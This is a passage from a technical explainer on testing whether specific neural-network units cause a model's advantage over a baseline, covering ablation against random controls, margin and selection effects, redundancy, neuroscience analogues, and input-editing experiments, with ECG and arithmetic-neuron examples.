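| Learned model only | 140 | 80 | 108 |
| Baseline only | 40 | 102 | 102 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 120 | 92 |
| Accuracy gap (percentage points) | +10.0 | −2.2 | +0.6 |

Ablating random units almost eliminates the gap too. A better measure is the share of the network's correct answers that it loses in each group. With the top units ablated, the network loses 63 of the 140 learned-only cases (45%) and 66 of the 760 both-right cases (8.7%), a fivefold difference. (The table shows 80 remaining learned-only cases instead of 77 because the ablation also corrects three cases that both models got wrong. It also corrects four baseline-only cases.) With random units ablated, the network loses 35 learned-only cases (25%) and 66 both-right cases (8.7%), nearly a threefold difference.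 The fivefold difference is therefore weaker evidence that the top units contribute to the network's advantage than it would seem without the random sets.

### Why any damage hurts learned-only cases most

The network's margin on a sample is the distance between its score for the correct answer and the point where its answer would change. Cases the baseline gets wrong are often hard for the network too, so many learned-only cases have narrow margins.

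A convenient scale for margins with two classes is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The network's answer changes when the log-odds cross zero, where p is 0.5. If an ablation lowers the log-odds by 1 on every sample, a probability of 0.60 falls to 0.36 and a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.97. Only the first answer becomes wrong, so accuracy doesn't reflect the equal drop in log-odds on the second sample.

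Suppose that 80 of the 140 learned-only cases have narrow margins, compared with 80 of the 760 both-right cases. Splitting the losses by margin gives:

| Ablated units | Margin | Learned-only cases lost | Both-right cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | Narrow | 48 of 80 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Top 20 | Wide | 15 of 60 (25%) | 34 of 680 (5%) |
| Random 20 | Narrow | 32 of 80 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
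| Random 20 | Wide | 3 of 60 (5%) | 34 of 680 (5%) |

Among samples with similar margins, ablating random units hurt both groups equally, so the threefold difference between the groups under random ablation came entirely from the margins. In both margin bands, ablating the top units still made the network lose a share of the learned-only cases that was 20 percentage points larger than the share it lost in the other group. Only this excess supports a causal role for the top units in the network's advantage.

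Selection adds to the problem, because learned-only cases include only samples the network got right. Suppose the network is practically guessing on 100 borderline samples that the baseline gets wrong. About 50 of its guesses are right, and those become learned-only cases. If a harmless change to the network has the same effect as guessing again, the network will now get about 25 of those 50 wrong. It loses about 50% of the learned-only cases, but its accuracy on all 100 samples stays about the same because it now gets about 25 of the other 50 right.

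Matching on margin doesn't remove this effect entirely, since a lucky success can have a fairly wide margin. New data helps if the groups don't depend on the tested network's answers. One can then compare all of the baseline's errors with all of its successes and count gains as well as losses. If the numbers in the first table held on the new data, ablating the top units would lower the network's accuracy on the baseline's 200 errors from 70% to 40%, while ablating random units would lower it to 54%. On the baseline's 800 successes, either ablation would lower accuracy from 95% to 87%.

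In this example, the random sets happen to damage both-right cases exactly as much as the top units do. Usually they will do less damage, and a weaker disturbance changes only the answers closest to the boundary. One can then enlarge the random sets until the network loses as many both-right cases as it does with the top units, and compare the losses on learned-only cases at that size. It also helps to record the change in log-odds for every sample, because this measure doesn't depend on which answers flipped.

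The two classes also need separate comparisons. In an earlier example, 130 of the 140 learned-only cases belonged to the first class. Ablating a unit that detects this class makes the network answer "second class" more often, which can cause errors in nearly all the learned-only cases but in only about half of the both-right ones. The effect would look specific to the network's advantage even though the unit doesn't detect what the baseline misses.

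### Damage to single classes

Published ablation studies have mostly tested units that respond to one class, so they measure a different kind of specificity. Morcos and colleagues defined a unit's class selectivity as

(m − o) / (m + o),

where m is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and o is its mean on all other classes. They ablated units one at a time and checked whether the selective ones mattered more to the network's error. In a network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

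Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. One unit in their scene classifier responded to beds. Ablating it lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes changes the average by only 0.06 points. The same would happen in the Swedish ECG data. Learned-only cases make up 2.4% of the patients, so ablating a unit responsible for a third of them would change overall accuracy by 0.8 points.

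The largest of 365 drops will often look impressive by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer, and found that ablating single units did more damage to particular classes. They also found that ablating selective units did little harm to overall accuracy, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but tended to do more harm to some class. A small effect on overall accuracy therefore doesn't make these units unimportant.

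They also tested whether correlation could predict which class ablating a unit would hurt most. For each unit, they computed the correlation between its activation and the network's predicted probability for every class, then trained a simple classifier on these correlations using units from three networks. On two other networks, it picked the right class from 365 for 38% of the units. This is probably the most encouraging result for screening units by correlation, though a unit that pushes the network towards a class will tend to correlate with that class's predicted probability. A unit's effect on the network is less directly related to its correlation with relative accuracy.

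Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much ablating each one hurt performance, rather than by correlation. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing whole sets on held-out images, which prevents lucky choices from inflating the result. The ski-resort pattern held across all 365 kinds of scene. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy at telling it from other scenes to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. A small group of units can therefore provide most of what a network needs for one distinction. Most of the important units correlated positively with their class, but so did many others, and a correlation ranking would have to find the small group among them.

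### Arithmetic neurons

The published experiment most like the comparison of learned-only and both-right cases comes from a study of mental arithmetic in language models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used patching to find the neurons that matter. They gave the model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one neuron's activation with its value on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and computed

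effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)].

Here r is the correct answer to the first prompt and r′ is the answer to the second. P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the replacement. If the probability of r falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of r′ rises from 0.01 to 0.02, both fractions equal 1, and so does the effect. The measure uses relative changes, so a rise of one percentage point can count as much as a fall of 40.

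In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Most of these neurons followed simple patterns. For example, one was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection of these patterns a "bag of heuristics".

To test a heuristic, they set all its neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that didn't. The model had answered all these prompts correctly before, so both groups were selected for success, although the model's margins on them may still have differed. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on the others. In a second experiment, they looked up which heuristics applied to each prompt and ablated some of those heuristics' neurons. This did far more damage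 than ablating the same number of random neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

Ranking neurons by activity can be misleading. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but together these neurons pushed the model slightly less towards the correct answer. A neuron's influence depends on its outgoing weights as well as its activation, and an activity screen measures only the activation.

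Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, extended this work to three formats: symbols, Python code and word problems. They identified important neurons separately for each format and kept those shared by all three. Ablating the shared neurons quickly degraded the model's arithmetic, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. Matching the random neurons by activity as well as number would make this comparison stricter, since many neurons may do very little on any arithmetic prompt.

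They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying roughly 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons instead corrected almost none.

These figures need care because both runs were solving the same calculation. Naganna and colleagues took the neurons from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a linear classifier could read the right answer from the model's internal state more than half the time. The copied activations may therefore have contained the finished answer instead of helping to compute it. Patching between two ECGs with occlusions has the same weakness, since a late unit may encode only the class "occlusion". One can check this by also patching from an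 ECG that has normal T waves and an occlusion both models detect. If this donor corrects just as many failures, the unit probably encodes the class and not the T wave.

### Redundancy

Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why ablating one heuristic left most answers intact. Some neurons failed to respond to prompts that fit their pattern, and several heuristics usually supported the same answer, so the others could make up for the missing one.

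In the extreme case, removing a unit that matters can leave every answer unchanged. Suppose the network recognises an occlusion when the evidence from the T wave reaches 1, and two units each supply 1. If we remove either unit, the other still supplies enough evidence. Removing both might make the network get 60 of the 140 learned-only cases wrong. If we tested the units only one at a time, we would conclude that neither contributes to the advantage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this as a general problem with ablating single units.

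Some training methods encourage such backups. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network could cope by copying the same information into just enough units to withstand the usual amount of dropout. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to one layer of their scene classifier, ablating a single unit in that layer did much less damage to any class.

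The remedy is to ablate units in groups, starting with the near copies that appear together in the ranking. A backup unit might not be a near copy, though. It might detect the same occlusions from a different cue, and its activation might correlate only weakly with the first unit's. Such backups can be found by adding units to the ablated group one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose ablation loses the most additional learned-only cases. Because this search picks the largest loss at every step, the final group needs to be tested on fresh samples and compared with random groups of the same size.

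Ablation also tests only the network we trained. Leavitt and Morcos stress that a trained network may depend on a selective unit even though training could have produced an equally good network without one. To find out whether the advantage requires the feature, we would need to retrain the network, for example on recordings with the feature removed.

### Neurons that predict a monkey's choices

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about correlation and cause in animal brains. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, trained monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and to answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity gradually builds up as the monkey decides.

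They measured how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same, using a score that works like the AUC. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so a ranking by correlation would put LIP neurons far ahead. But silencing MT with a drug reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by only 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. The drug was working in LIP, because in a separate task where the monkeys could freely choose either target, silencing LIP made them less likely to choose the target on the side of the visual field opposite the silenced area.

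Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, disputed the conclusion that LIP plays no part in such decisions. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. All four of their monkeys became biased against the target on the opposite side. The bias faded over a few hundred trials although the neurons stayed silent, so other parts of the brain presumably compensated. A network with fixed weights can't relearn during a test, but its redundant units can compensate for silenced ones from the first sample.

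In both studies, a neuron's strong correlation with a choice was a poor guide to how much the choice depended on that neuron. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a signal can predict a choice without causing it. The researchers measured the electrical activity around groups of neurons in MT and another visual area. One frequency band predicted choices with a score of 0.526, and the score was still 0.521 after they silenced the local neurons. The silenced neurons couldn't have been sending this signal on, so it probably reached the area from elsewhere. In a higher band, silencing lowered the score from 0.521 to 0.501, which is consistent with a causal role.

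### Editing the input

Ablation shows whether a unit matters but not which property of the sample it responds to. For that, one can change the suspected feature in the input while leaving everything the baseline measures unchanged. If h(x) stands for the baseline's features on an input x, the edited input x′ must satisfy

h(x′) = h(x).

The baseline's answer then can't move, and any change in the network's answer must come from something that the baseline ignores.

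For the short ST rule, an experimenter could reshape the T wave, blending the change in smoothly and leaving the trace unchanged up to the point where the rule measures ST height. Running the rule on the edited trace confirms that its answer is the same. If the unit detects abnormal T waves and the network uses it, both the unit's activation and the network's log-odds should change. If only the activation changes, the network may not use the unit, or other units may compensate for it. If only the log-odds change, the effect runs through other units.

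Combining the edit with patching shows how much of the effect depends on the unit. For example, giving one patient's ECG a normal T wave might lower the network's log-odds for an occlusion from 2.6 to 0.4. If we run the edited trace again but hold the unit at its activation from the original trace, the log-odds might fall only to 1.9. Holding the unit fixed shrinks the drop from 2.2 to 0.7, so about two thirds of the effect depends on the unit. When units interact, the shares for different units need not add up to 100%.

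Text can be edited very precisely. In the arithmetic experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model seemed to use the last digit to pick the answer to 56,510 times 52,373. One could change the last digit of every wrong option to 0, to match the correct answer. A baseline that estimates the product from rounded numbers would almost certainly pick the same option as before, because each option changes by at most 9 out of about three billion. If the model fails much more often after the change, it was relying on the last digit.

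An edited sample may look unnatural, and the network may react to that instead of to the feature. A control edit of similar size, made to an irrelevant part of the trace, measures this reaction. Edits in the opposite direction also help, such as adding an abnormal T wave to an ECG without one. As with ablation, a small change can flip the answer when the margin is narrow, so comparing changes in log-odds is better than counting changed answers.

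A generator network can make the edits when the inputs are photographs. Bau and colleagues studied one that produces pictures of churches. Switching off 20 of its units removed more than half of the tree area, and the generator filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 other units added doors, but only in sensible places, such as where a window had been, and not in the sky. Researchers could then run two classifiers on the same church with and without trees. If one classifier's score changed more than the other's, that would suggest it relies more on trees.

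When nobody has a feature in mind, a program can search for images that drive the two models apart. It starts from an image x₀ and changes it in small steps to increase

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖²,

where f is the network's log-odds for some class and λ sets the penalty for changing the baseline's features. Comparing the first and last images shows what can raise the network's score while the baseline sees almost no change. For the photograph classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared, a search for "airplane" might well end in pictures with plain blue borders.

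If the program can change every pixel freely, it often finds faint patterns that fool the network but mean nothing to a person. Bau and colleagues describe these adversarial attacks as targeting the units that matter most for a class, so a strong response from the top-ranked unit doesn't prove that the image contains the feature. Changing only the generator's inputs keeps the pictures more realistic. Any property the search finds must still be checked on real photographs, by comparing how often photographs with and without it are learned-only cases.
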